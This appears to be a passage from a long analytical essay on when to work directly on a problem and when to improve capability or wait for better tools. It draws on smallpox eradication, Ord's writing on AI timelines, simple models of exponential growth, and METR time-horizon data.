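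Other shortages were just as mundane. Imported vehicles took 12 to 18 months to arrive, and petrol allowances often lasted only a few days a month. Governments readily added hundreds of vaccinators but were reluctant to add one or two senior supervisors.

New inventions did matter. The two-pronged bifurcated needle used only a quarter of the usual dose of vaccine. Vaccinators learned to use it in 15 minutes and could then treat about 500 people a day. Intelligence was much more useful before these tools existed than after, because if cleverer researchers had produced the needle and the heat-stable vaccine a few decades earlier, they might have saved millions of lives.

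Smallpox eradication is also weaker evidence against the general route than it first appears, because good management is a general capability. People in public health have long debated whether to favour "vertical" programmes against a single disease or "horizontal" ones that strengthen basic health services. Henderson preferred vertical programmes, but his campaign worked through existing health services, trained thousands of their staff, and laid the basis for a wider vaccination programme against measles, polio and other diseases. The earlier malaria campaign had run separately from those services and hired away some of their best people by paying more. A targeted programme can add to general capability or reduce it, depending on how its managers run it.

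### When waiting costs too much

Suppose the WHO had waited five years to start the campaign, until an improvement halved its cost. It would have saved about $150 million. On the estimates above, the world would have lost about $5.4 billion in benefits and 7.5 million lives because of the delay.

Waiting for a better method sometimes means losing the chance to reach the goal. If a project takes six years and must finish within eight, a method that arrives after five years of waiting has to at least double the speed of the work, and no improvement is large enough if it arrives after eight.

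A project may have a deadline that people recognise only in hindsight. In the first four years of the smallpox programme in West Africa, the 18 participating countries had 23 changes of government. The area that became Bangladesh stopped transmission in 1970, but returning refugees brought the disease back in 1972. Henderson wrote that if the effort had begun "a year earlier or later, it might have failed".

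His remark is a warning against starting too early as well as too late. The World Health Assembly adopted the goal of eradication in 1959 but provided very little money or staff, and there was little progress over the next seven years. Work on an urgent problem still needs enough resources to pass the threshold.

### What only direct work reveals

At first, many senior officials thought that eradicating smallpox required enough vaccine and managers to organise its use. A WHO expert committee set a target of vaccinating at least 80 per cent of each population. In 1969, a survey in Central Java found that vaccinators had reached more than 95 per cent of its 23 million people. Yet the area recorded over 1,700 cases that year, nearly all among the people they had missed, and the committee responded by asking for 100 per cent coverage.

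Surveillance and containment, in which teams looked for outbreaks and vaccinated the people around them, turned out to matter more. The WHO's 1966 plan had included this method, but teams learned only through fieldwork how much it could achieve. In western and central Africa, they found that smallpox spread more slowly and less easily than most people had thought, so quick action could stop an outbreak.

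Better thinking alone could hardly have produced these findings, because the data did not exist. When Indian health workers began searching villages, they found tens or even hundreds of cases in places that had reported none. In Indonesia, workers discovered they could locate outbreaks over a wide area by showing schoolchildren a picture of the rash, because children between 8 and 12 knew almost everything that happened in their villages.

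Direct work can also reveal that a problem is harder than it looked. Many years after regulators licensed the oral polio vaccine, researchers discovered that its live virus could combine with certain other viruses and cause new outbreaks. The global polio programme was meant to take 12 years but was in its 25th year by 2013.

This is a good reason to begin some direct work early, but not to commit the whole budget at once. A trial in one region may reveal most of what a worldwide programme would. Laboratory tests, for example, were enough to show that much of the smallpox vaccine was bad.

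### Recognising the right problem

Working on the problem itself depends on people already being able to recognise the right problem and a workable way to solve it. Goldfeder and colleagues do not settle how to judge which tasks are useful, so their advice to concentrate does not help people choose a target.

Smallpox was an unusually good target for eradication, for reasons that experts could check in advance. It had no known animal host and no long-term carriers, and survivors were immune for life. The rash was easy to recognise, one dose of vaccine gave lasting protection, and many countries had already eliminated the disease. Even so, the World Health Assembly approved the campaign's budget with only two votes to spare, and the WHO's director-general expected it to fail. The WHO had spent 20 per cent or more of its funds on malaria in the 1960s. The attempt to eradicate malaria failed,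 after costing more than $2.5 billion between 1957 and 1975.

Henderson and Klepac count seven global eradication programmes begun by 2013, only one of which had succeeded. The attempts may still have been a good investment overall, since the smallpox and malaria campaigns together cost about $2.8 billion, and the estimated benefits of ending smallpox cover that in less than three years. But this rough calculation ignores inflation and the cost of the other five programmes, and the result depends on one very large success. A funder who can afford only one or two programmes can't count on choosing one that succeeds.

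Henderson wanted four things in place before anyone launched another eradication programme: a reasonably thorough plan, an established research programme, success in a large trial area, and firm commitments from most of the countries with a stake in the result. At a meeting in August 1980 about which disease to eradicate next, three months after the official end of smallpox, he and the virologist Frank Fenner said there was no suitable candidate. In 2013, he made an exception only for guinea worm. Campaigners had no vaccine or medicine for it, but they had a workable method that combined water filters, new wells and education. Their programme was then in its 27th year, 13 years past its target date.

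## The case for changing the mix over time

Henderson wanted research and a large trial to come before another worldwide eradication campaign. Some people see the whole choice between general and targeted work as a similar question of order, because they think each is right at a different time.

### Why the timing of work matters

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord applied this idea to the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential. He expected work on that risk to continue for decades and described five effects that make an hour of that work worth more or less depending on when someone does it.

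Nearsightedness about distant problems is a reason to wait. Ord imagines someone who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer. She may then learn that AI was not the largest risk, that she had studied the wrong part of it, that ordinary AI researchers would have done the same work anyway, or that regulation mattered more. If she had worked later, she would have known better what to work on.

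Three effects are reasons to act early:

- Course setting means finding out whether effort is going in the right direction and changing it if not. The earlier the correction, the more work benefits from it.
- Self-improvement is a lasting gain in ability that costs little to maintain, such as a degree, better time management or political influence. People who gain it sooner can use it for longer. For an organisation, Ord thought that lowering the risk of collapse was a particularly important form.
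- Growth means using labour now to have more labour later. Money in the stock market might buy twice as much labour after two or three decades. Recruitment can grow faster, because new members recruit others, and Ord thought one early hour of it could well produce a hundred later hours. It slows once the people who are easiest to interest have joined, and very fast growth may change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.

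The last effect, serial depth, is a reason to start some specific work earlier. Some research has stages that must be done in order, like the storeys of a skyscraper, so adding people at the end helps little. Ord was less certain of this effect than of the others, and the business examples he knew of suggested starting a couple of years ahead at most.

He concluded that general work should come first, because money, influence and supporters can be put to many uses, and that most specific research should come later. Career advice might change in the same way over the decades, from building a movement to accumulating flexible resources to doing specialist technical work.

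Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, and that work on growth or direction could produce ten times as much value. If both figures use the same baseline, an hour of growth work could be worth more than a hundred hours of specific research. These figures were Ord's judgements, and he suggested that quantitative models might improve on them.

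He allowed for some early specific research. It may show whether a risk is real or which part of it to study, as fieldwork did for smallpox. It may also give a subject academic credibility, or keep donors and recruits interested when everything else is abstract. In each case, the research mainly benefits later work.

The argument is weaker for the funder with twenty diseases, because more people die each year that a cure is delayed. By contrast, a safeguard against a catastrophe in 2045 does as much good if it is ready in 2044 as in 2025, so waiting is harmless provided people finish it in time.

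### When the deadline is close or unknown

Ord assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. He took this from a survey of 174 experts, whose median date for a 50 per cent chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. Among respondents from a list of the top 100 AI researchers, the median was 2050.

With only five years, most of the effort should go into specific work, with general improvements limited to those that pay off within months. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note from a research organisation, puts the past growth of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, at 10 to 25 per cent a year. If effort spent on growth multiplies at those rates, it becomes 1.6 to 3 times as large in five years and 17 to 800 times as large in thirty, though growth would probably level off long before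 the top of that range. The problem is also easier to see from five years away, and research with five one-year stages has to begin at once.

The choice is harder when the time available is unknown. Ord's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026) argues that expert disagreement should leave people with a wide range of possible dates. His own forecast is for transformative AI, which he defines as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date is 2038, and his 80 per cent interval runs from 3 to 100 years. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (August 2026), an interview with Wiblin, he kept the 2038 median but could not rule out that transformative AI would arrive in nine months.

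Ord warns against choosing whichever plausible date is most convenient. He also warns against waiting until the date is clear, because by then only crude responses may be left. Planning only for the most likely date is also a mistake. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo estimates that such AI is most likely to arrive during the next US presidential term, but he gives that term only a 35 per cent chance. A plan that works only in that term would therefore be wrong about two times in three.

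Slow projects can keep most of their value despite this uncertainty. Ord sees about a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within five years, so a book, which takes about five years to have a real effect, keeps about 80 per cent of the value it would otherwise have. He used to think it was too late to write another one. If a project is worthless when it finishes too late, a five-year project matches an immediate one if it would be worth 1.25 times as much when finished in time. A project that finishes in 2038 would need to be worth twice as much.

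Ord thinks people's best option is often several times better than their second best. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be the best about half the time after allowing for the chance of finishing too late. His example is Giving What We Can, which he and the philosopher Will MacAskill launched in 2009 to encourage giving to people in the poorest countries. More than 10,000 people had joined by 2026, and he estimates its impact at thousands of times what he would have achieved alone. He chose this example knowing it had succeeded, and many new organisations fail.

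Another reason he gives for doing direct work now is that fewer people work on AI safety and governance than probably will later, so each person's contribution counts for more. He thinks that in some cases this matters more than the risk of finishing too late.

An unknown date therefore calls for a mix of quick and slow projects, and the right mix changes as time passes. In 2014, Ord recommended more general work "over the next decade", which ended in 2024. His median estimate in 2026 put the date about 12 years away, so by his reasoning specific research should now have a larger share than it did in 2014.

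Not everyone thinks the first stage is complete. Ord's 2014 essay was first published by the Global Priorities Project. Twelve years later, an EA Forum editor featured it again and asked whether the movement should have put more into funding, power, general expertise and community. One reader answered that the movement still lacked the talent and power needed for big problems, and had several times drawn people and money away from good sources of growth. This is one person's impression, but it points to a weakness in any plan to change the mix on a set date, which may arrive before the first stage has produced enough capability to use.

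### Leaving problems to later AI

AI adds another reason to wait, since later systems may do the work themselves. Some people take this to the extreme of arguing that the only problem to work on now is alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They reason that if very capable AI has the wrong goals, no other preparation will matter, and if it has the right ones, it can solve everything else.

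MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, accept part of this argument. They expect that AI that can do researchers' work will produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. If AI will soon make drug discovery much faster, searching for candidates by hand today helps only until that AI arrives. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, which they expect to come late, although they want a few people to develop expertise in it.

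How much the funder gains from searching for a cure by hand depends on when drug-discovery AI arrives. Suppose the search takes six years by hand and one year with the AI. If the AI arrives in year 10, starting by hand now brings the cure five years earlier, in year 6 instead of year 11. If it arrives in year 4, starting by hand gains nothing, because the AI finds the cure in year 5. With a 4 in 5 chance of the later date and a 1 in 5 chance of the earlier one, starting now brings the cure forward by four years on average.

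Some problems arise before AI can help with them. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of a group that uses moderately capable AI to seize control of a country. More powerful AI might later be able to help restore the balance of power, but the group would control it. AI may also be able to distort public debate before it can help people protect themselves from this. In other cases, early work can postpone the problem. For example, a treaty against sending probes to settle other star systems would leave time to use better AI to decide how settlement should happen.

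Other problems can only be dealt with well before they arise. Countries are already setting norms for autonomous weapons, and those norms may last. The most recent major agreement on outer space has lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged. Treaties take years to negotiate, and officials need time to learn, however good their AI advisers are.

Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China could each promise to share the benefits if it builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, first. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of getting all of it. Once one side has won, it has no reason to make that bargain. A treaty signed in advance would still need a way to bind the winner, which is a hard problem.

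Early work can also make later AI useful sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest collecting good data in a particular field, preparing well-defined questions, and removing rules that stop officials from using advanced AI. They think gaining even a few months could matter a great deal when progress is fast. Such work is targeted at a particular field or office, but its value comes from a general capability that other people are building.

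Their list of problems that need attention now depends on the order in which AI gains abilities. If AI became good at negotiation and policy before it became useful to people plotting a coup, the list would be shorter. They give reasons for the order they expect, but nobody has seen such a period.

### Disagreements about what to do now

Dickens (2025), in *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, agrees that problems will remain after alignment but doubts that ordinary research can solve them if transformative AI comes within ten years. His examples include misuse, the welfare of AI systems and permanent mass unemployment. He compares them to philosophical problems on which people have made very little progress in 300 years, and adds that most research addresses only one of them.

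He considers four alternatives: studying which approach would help most, pausing AI development, building human-level AI to help and perhaps pausing before superintelligence, and steering superintelligence towards solving the problems itself. He favours a pause, though he doubts that people can achieve one and isn't certain it would help. So a short deadline doesn't always favour targeted work, because gaining time may be more useful than starting work that can't be finished in time.

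In March 2026 a commenter, calebp, replied that if people can make progress on these problems, human-level AI can too, and that very powerful systems would almost by definition be better philosophers than people are now. Dickens had already pointed out that superintelligence could arrive before the answers, because he expects AI to be better at AI research than at philosophy. People may also ignore the answers. For example, he says nearly all moral philosophers agree that factory farming is wrong, yet it continues. Calebp's reply addresses whether AI could find good answers, but not whether they would come in time or whether anyone would act on them.

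Another commenter wanted a pause but had no idea how to help bring one about. They work on the concentration of power, where they did have some idea of how to make progress. So the best use of one person's time may differ from the best use of everyone's time.

Forethought makes a similar distinction between people and money. Its note compares three dates for fully automated AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. It estimates that, provided AI does not take over, the future would be worth 30 to 50 per cent more with the 2035 date than the 2027 one. Someone who could cut the risk of a takeover by 1 percentage point before 2035 would therefore need to cut it by up to 1.5 points before 2027 to do as much good. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers could plausibly make the larger cut, because few others could act in time. Funders probably can't, because new projects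 could hardly absorb tens of billions of dollars so quickly. Forethought has low confidence in these figures.

Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, leans towards planning for earlier dates, because people can change their plans if AI arrives later than they prepared for but can't recover lost time if it arrives sooner. He suggests planning for about the 30th percentile of possible dates, which on Ord's forecast is between 5 and 12 years away. He makes an exception for work such as building a community, which nobody can rush at the end. He also thinks school pupils should plan for later dates than people already working at AI companies, even if they agree on the forecast.

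### Deciding task by task

This suggests delaying a task only when waiting improves information or tools faster than it loses time. Ord's factor of ten over 30 years is a gain of about 8 per cent a year, which makes delay worthwhile while the yearly chance of being too late stays below about 7 per cent. His 1 in 5 chance over five years is a little over 4 per cent a year, so waiting is better. But the factor of ten was a judgement about a problem decades away, and it depended on the work still being possible to finish at the end. If another year of waiting now adds only 3 per cent, the gain is smaller than the 4 per cent risk, and it is better to start now.

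The best timing for the funder can differ between projects on the same disease. If good drug-discovery AI looks close, the funder can put off the search for drug candidates. But a study that follows patients for five years should start now, because better AI won't shorten the five years and may need the data the study produces.

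## How the growth curve changes the best plan

Whether to start a job now or get better at it first depends on how long the job would take today and how fast capability is rising. A small model combines these two factors. The running example is a job that would take 120 months at today's speed, which for the funder could be all twenty cures at six months each.

### Improve first, then work

Suppose the same people do both the improving and the work, and they improve first. They finish after

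$$T = x + \frac{N}{r(x)}$$

- $N$ is the length of the job in months at today's speed.
- $x$ is the number of months they spend on improvement.
- $r(x)$ is their speed after that, as a multiple of today's, so $r(0) = 1$.
- $T$ is the month in which they finish.

Each month spent on improvement delays the work by a month, so it is worthwhile only if it shortens the work by more than a month. If speed rises by 2 per cent in the first month, that takes about 2.4 months off a 120-month job but only 0.6 months off a 30-month job. The break-even length, called the critical time, is about 50 months at today's speed. Improving or waiting first finishes longer jobs sooner. Improvement should also come at the beginning, because the same training halfway through would speed up only the second half of the job.

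For exponential growth, write speed as $r(x) = e^{x/c}$. Here $c$ is the e-folding time, the number of months in which speed multiplies by about 2.72, and it is 1.44 times the doubling time. $T$ is lowest where its slope is zero:

$$1 - \frac{N}{c}\,e^{-x/c} = 0$$

Solving for $x$ and putting the answer back into the first formula gives

$$x = c \ln\frac{N}{c}, \qquad T = c\left(1 + \ln\frac{N}{c}\right)$$

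If $N$ is smaller than $c$, the logarithm is negative and the job should start at once, so the critical time is $c$. For longer jobs, speed reaches $N/c$ by the end of the improvement, and the job then takes $c$ months, whatever its original length. So the rule is to keep improving until the job would take $c$ months, and then start.

Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (1999), derived these results for astronomers who wait for faster computers. They assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months, which makes the critical time 26 months. Any calculation that would take less than that should start immediately. One that would take 41.2 months should wait a year, because it would then take 26 months on a new machine and finish 3.25 months earlier than if it had started at once.

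### Faster and slower exponential growth

The table applies the formulas to the 120-month job.

| Speed doubles every | Critical time | Months of improvement | Speed by then | Job ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 26 months | 40 | 4.6 times today's | month 66 |
| 7 months | 10 months | 25 | 12 times | month 35 |
| 4 months | 6 months | 17.5 | 21 times | month 23 |

Faster growth makes the general route more attractive, but the period of improvement should be longest, about 44 months, when speed doubles roughly every 31 months. If growth is faster than that, improvement should end earlier because a few doublings are soon enough. If growth is slower, each month of improvement brings too little to justify continuing for that long. If speed takes more than 83 months to double, the job should start at once.

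Space travel has the same structure, since a ship that leaves later may be faster. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, described an "incentive trap", in which civilisations put off a voyage because they expect later travellers to overtake anyone who leaves now. His calculation for a trip to Barnard's Star showed that one departure date gives the earliest arrival, so the trap has a way out. *Energy, incessant obsolescence, and the first interstellar missions* (2011) presents the more pessimistic idea that a later probe will always arrive first, but only as a postulate. In the exponential model, the postulate is false for any trip shorter than the critical time.

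Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, estimated that top speeds grew by 4.72 per cent a year, doubling every 15 years, from an 1804 steam locomotive to the Voyager 1 spacecraft. At that rate, travellers facing a 100-year trip should wait 33 years before leaving and would arrive 55 years from now. Trips that would take less than about 22 years aren't worth delaying.

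Kennedy had assumed growth of only 1.4 per cent a year. At that rate, the same travellers should leave after about 24 years and would arrive after 96. Heller warns that small changes in the growth rate greatly change such predictions, and the two arrival dates here are 41 years apart. But if the travellers plan for 1.4 per cent and speed actually grows by 4.72 per cent, they arrive only about two years later than they could have. Near the best departure date, waiting another year shortens the trip by almost exactly a year, so leaving moderately early or late delays arrival only slightly.

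### Linear growth, ceilings and jumps

Exponential growth can stop. Simons Foundation's *A Reckoning for Moore’s Law* (2020) describes how, before the turn of the millennium, a scientist who wanted a computer more than twice as fast only had to wait two years. Suppose speed doubles every 18 months but can never exceed three times today's level. Speed reaches that ceiling in month 28.5. The job then takes 40 months and ends in month 68.5, less than three months later than with unlimited growth. But someone who doesn't notice the ceiling and keeps trying to increase speed until month 40 wastes more than 11 months. A ceiling above 4.6 times today's speed would make no difference, because the best plan starts the job before speed gets that high.

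With linear growth, $r(x) = 1 + kx$, and the best plan is

$$x = \frac{\sqrt{Nk} - 1}{k}$$

The critical time is $1/k$. If speed rises each month by 2 per cent of today's level, $k$ is 0.02, and the people doing the 120-month job should spend about 27 months improving before they begin. They then finish in month 105, only 15 months sooner than if they had started at once. That saving may not justify the risk that the improvement is smaller than expected.

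Early data may not show whether growth is linear or exponential. Speed that doubles every 18 months initially rises by about 3.9 per cent a month. If growth continues in a straight line, the best plan is to improve for 30 months and finish in month 86. If it is exponential, the best plan is to improve for 40 months and finish in month 66. Someone who plans for exponential growth and gets linear growth finishes in month 87, and someone who makes the opposite mistake finishes in month 68. As in the space example, planning for the wrong curve delays the finish only slightly, here by one or two months, but makes the predicted finishing date wrong by about 20 months.

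Growth may also accelerate. Suppose the first doubling takes 18 months and each later one takes 20 per cent less time than the one before. All the doublings then fit into 90 months, so the formula gives infinite speed at month 90. That is impossible, but it doesn't affect the plan, because the best choice is to start the job around month 44, at eight times today's speed, and finish around month 59.

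A sudden jump in speed works differently, because improvement brings nothing until it happens. If speed multiplies by a factor $J$ in month $D$, someone who waits finishes in month $D + N/J$. Waiting is therefore quicker only if

$$D < N\left(1 - \frac{1}{J}\right)$$

Waiting finishes the 120-month job sooner only if a doubling arrives before month 60, a tenfold jump before month 108, or a hundredfold jump before month 119. Once the jump is large, its date matters much more than its size. Waiting for only part of the $D$ months gains nothing, so the sensible choices are to start at once or to wait the full $D$ months.

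The probability of the jump matters even more. If the jump has a chance $p$ of happening in month $D$ and otherwise never happens, the right-hand side must be multiplied by $p$. A tenfold jump with a 1 in 10 chance is worth waiting for only if we will know within 11 months whether it happens. In a passage quoted on the website Centauri Dreams, Kennedy argued that interstellar travellers would be wrong to delay in the hope of a breakthrough that the known growth rate doesn't imply. He thought that overall growth combined advances in many related fields, so a discovery in one field was unlikely to change it suddenly.

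### When the work can use new tools as they arrive

So far, a month spent on improvement has meant a month without work on the problem. With passive gains, other people make the improvements, so the work can continue in the meantime. Waiting can still help, but only if a job already under way can't be moved to the new tools. For example, an astronomer with money for only one computer has to keep using it, and a spaceship can't change its engines between the stars.

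If the job can move to better tools freely, it speeds up as they improve. By month $T$ the total work done is the area under the speed curve, and the job ends when that area equals $N$:

$$\int_0^T e^{t/c}\,dt = c\left(e^{T/c} - 1\right) = N, \qquad T = c \ln\left(1 + \frac{N}{c}\right)$$

When machine speed doubles every 18 months, a job that would take 120 months on today's machine can start now and finish in 45 months by continually moving to faster machines. Waiting for one better machine and running the whole job on it takes 66 months, including the wait. With continual upgrades, any delay in starting makes the finish later.

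Someone who starts this job after 18 months works for 31 months instead of 45 and finishes in month 49. Waiting therefore saves almost 14 months of work but delays the result by about four months, which is worthwhile for a busy researcher but not for a patient who needs the result.

Waiting can also avoid purchases that will soon be out of date. In *Computational Asteroseismology*, his dissertation on pulsating stars, Metcalfe (2001) described linking 64 cheap computers to run millions of models of these stars. He found that his calculations had been short enough under the 26-month rule to justify starting at once, but he regretted his choice of parts. For a few hundred dollars more, he could have bought circuit boards that accepted later processors, and by 2001 he could have nearly tripled the machine's speed for the price of the processors alone. With upgradable equipment, a job that should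 otherwise wait can start now.

AI projects can often upgrade more easily than computers or spaceships. In *The Lazy Tyranny of the Wait Calculation* (One Useful Thing, 2024), Ethan Mollick of Wharton described two projects he thought his teams could have waited on. One was a board game that guided groups through innovation. When GPT-4 arrived, he could give it similar instructions and get a few dozen ideas in minutes. A reader replied that a project in progress can adopt a new model and keep its data, tests and understanding of the problem.

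Mollick raised a similar objection to his own argument, since he could not have written the instructions without years of building games. This complicates the model because doing the job can itself raise $r$. He also warned that people who keep putting projects off for a better AI may never start anything. Under the formula, waiting until the AI can do the whole job is an efficient plan, but the formula leaves out whatever they would have learned or enjoyed.

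### When the growth rate is uncertain

Suppose speed is equally likely to double every 4 months or not to rise at all, and only people who invest in improvement can find out. If they must fix $x$ in advance, the expected finishing date is

$$\mathbb{E}[T] = x + \frac{N}{2}\,2^{-x/4} + \frac{N}{2}$$

The last term doesn't depend on $x$, so the best plan is the one for a job half as long, which is to improve for about 13.5 months. The job then finishes in month 25 if speed grows and in month 133 or 134 if it doesn't, so the expected finish is about month 79.

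Checking progress after two months works better. If speed is doubling every 4 months, it will be 41 per cent higher by then, which should be easy to see. If speed hasn't improved, the job starts immediately and ends in month 122. If it has, improvement continues to month 17.5 and the job ends in month 23. The expected finish is about month 73, only about a month later than for someone who knew the growth rate from the outset.

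The check has to be fairly reliable. If it gives the wrong answer one time in ten and people act on it without checking again, the expected finish is about month 77. If it is wrong more than about one time in six, they would do better to ignore it and improve for 13.5 months. Slow growth is harder to detect because, with 18-month doubling, speed rises by only 8 per cent in two months, which could easily be chance. A team with growth this slow should use a longer trial period or a more precise measure.

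Stopping an improvement programme is easier if nobody has committed much to it. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how firms adopt AI when the technology is changing fast, finds that uncertainty is a reason to delay irreversible commitments. A small pilot can still be worth starting early if its lessons will still be useful when the next AI model arrives. The analysis doesn't support a general rule in favour of either waiting or moving fast. It also implies that adoption statistics are hard to interpret, because a firm with a large AI system in use may be ahead of its rivals or may have committed too soon to a design that can't absorb later progress.

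### Deadlines

A deadline can reverse the choice between plans and make the average finishing date a poor guide. In the example with even odds, suppose the job is worthless unless it ends by month 120. Starting at once is certain to succeed, although it has the latest expected finish. The plan with a two-month check succeeds only half the time, because it finishes in month 122 if speed doesn't grow. If the deadline is month 60 instead, starting at once is certain to fail, while the plan with the check still succeeds half the time.

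If the deadline is unknown but has the same chance of arriving each month, the plan that finishes soonest is also the most likely to succeed, at least when the growth rate is known. If that chance is 1 per cent, someone who starts the 120-month job at once has a 30 per cent chance of finishing in time. Someone who first spends 40 months improving, doubling their capability every 18 months, has a 52 per cent chance.

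If partly finished work still has value, someone who wants to get as much done as possible by month $B$ should choose $x$ to maximise $r(x)(B - x)$. With exponential growth, this means working on the problem for the last $c$ months before any deadline, or starting at once if fewer than $c$ months are left. With 18-month doubling and a 60-month deadline, the best plan is to improve capability for 34 months and then work on the problem for 26, which yields as much as 96 months of work at today's speed. With a 36-month deadline, the best plan yields 38 months' worth of work, compared with 36 from starting at once.

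In *The longest training run*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) applied this calculation to training AI models. A developer with a fixed budget and deadline can start early on today's chips, or later on chips that do more computing per dollar. Based on how fast they estimated chips were improving, no run should last longer than about 3.6 years. A later start also allows the developer to use better algorithms, and including this cut the limit to 1.2 years. Epoch AI, the research organisation that published the calculation, now puts the limit at 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2, using newer estimates of how fast chips and algorithms improve.

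Rising budgets are another reason to wait only if the developer can't change equipment during a run. In that case, Sevilla and colleagues found that rising budgets and better chips together cut the limit to about 9 months. If the developer can use new money to add chips along the way, the limit goes back up to 3.6 years, because the developer can benefit from the growing budget without delaying the start.

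Developers don't seem to plan this way, so the calculation is better evidence of what would be efficient than of what they do. *Empirical Evidence Against The Longest Training Run* examines about 95 past runs, which used chips that were 2.5 years out of date on average. New chips appeared every year or two and most runs were much shorter than that, so starting slightly later would usually have brought no better hardware. Chips also keep some value after a run ends. The longest run lasted six months, which is within most of the limits the model predicted, but many other models would have predicted that too. An Epoch researcher replied that developers mostly weigh further training against the disadvantages of a late release, and that an upper limit of about a year was still plausible.

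### Results that arrive one at a time

Each cure is valuable to the funder as soon as it is ready, even if the others are not. At today's speed, one of the twenty cures would arrive every six months from month 6 to month 120, with an average arrival in month 63. If the researchers first spend 40 months improving, doubling their speed every 18 months, the last cure arrives in month 66, 54 months sooner. But the average cure arrives in month 53, only 10 months sooner, and the first few arrive much later than they would at today's speed.

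To make the average cure arrive as early as possible, the funder can use the same formula with $N$ set to 63. The researchers should then improve for 23 months. The average cure arrives in month 49 and the last in month 72 or 73. Taking into account patients who need treatment now therefore cuts the period of improvement almost in half, but the researchers should still improve first.

Dangers can also accumulate during the wait. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models when to pause AI development for safety research. A later pause leaves people unprotected against the earlier risks, so waiting helps in this model only if stronger AI makes the research more productive and early knowledge would have gone out of date. In one calculation, a pause at a stage named the Automated Coder lowers the probability of catastrophe by 60 percentage points, to 15 per cent, and no later pause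 lowers it further.

### When the target may be wrong

Improved capability is still useful if the target changes, but much of the work on a particular solution may not be. Suppose there is an even chance that people finish the 120-month job, find it was the wrong one, and have to do another of the same length. The expected amount of work rises from 120 to 180 months. If capability doubles every 18 months, they should spend 50 months improving it instead of 40. They then finish in month 68 if the first target was right and in month 85 if it was wrong. Someone who starts the job at once finishes in month 120 or month 240.

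A deadline strengthens this advantage. If the deadline is month 130, someone who starts at once has time for only one attempt, so the chance of success is 50 per cent. Someone who improves first has time for two. But with linear growth of 2 per cent a month, their first attempt ends in month 105 and there isn't time for another, so improving first no longer helps.

The example understates the value of direct work, because people often discover a mistake before the end. Ord's nearsightedness argument favours waiting when the new information will come from elsewhere, but sometimes only the work itself can reveal the problem, as with smallpox. Suppose that three months of direct work would show whether a job is 120 months long or only 20. The same test would take less than three weeks after 40 months of improvement, which is a reason to delay it. But a 20-month job is below the critical time,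 so someone who tests first would finish it in month 23, while someone who improves for 40 months first would finish in month 44. Testing early is better than improving for 40 months regardless if the chance that the job is short is more than about one in eight.

### A time horizon is not a speed

The 7-month and 4-month doublings in the table resemble the rates researchers have reported for AI time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* explains that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses the time a human expert would take as its measure of a task's difficulty. If the horizon goes from one hour to two, the system can do harder tasks, but it may do the old ones no faster. The reported rates therefore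 don't imply that AI will finish a 120-month project in 23 months.

An exponential rise in the horizon could produce a sudden jump in working speed. Suppose a project consists of tasks that each take an expert 40 hours, and an AI system is useful only if it can complete a whole task. If its horizon starts at one hour and doubles every four months, AI makes almost no difference for 21 months and may then speed up the project greatly. At a 50 per cent success rate, people would still have to find and fix the failures, and parts of the project that AI can't speed up would limit the gain.

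The horizon also depends on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that at the end of 2026 the horizon will be years to decades, at 50 per cent reliability, on fairly difficult software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. That forecast is of little use for predicting progress on the funder's cures, which take a long time to check. To estimate $r$ for a medical project, the funder would do better to time the same kind of study with this year's tools and with last year's.

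## What is known about the pace of AI gains

How long to wait for better AI depends on how fast AI is improving. Researchers most often cite two measures of this, METR's time horizons and Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Both show faster growth since 2024, but neither shows whether it will speed up again.

### Time horizons

METR measures AI models' time horizons by timing people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software and research, and then running the models on the same tasks. Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. METR fits a curve to this decline, and the horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. METR's public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, also uses a stricter 80 per cent threshold.

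In its January 2026 table, METR (2026) put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023), 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). Growth sped up from about 2.5 minutes a month between the first two models to about 29 minutes a month between the last two.

The doubling time depends on which models go into the fit.

| Models released | Horizon doubles every | Growth in a year |
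|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

A horizon of one working month (about 167 hours) is five doublings away from 320 minutes. AI would reach it in mid-2028 at the slowest of these rates and in February 2027 at the fastest.

Doubling times are shorter for recent models, which suggests acceleration, but these estimates are based on few models and depend on METR's choice of tasks. The estimated doubling time since 2024 is 89 days, but it was 109 days with the previous set of tasks and a slightly different set of models.

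The speed-up may also have a temporary cause. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) accounts for a sizeable share of spending on computing power. A developer who has raised that share from 5 to 50 per cent can double it only once more.

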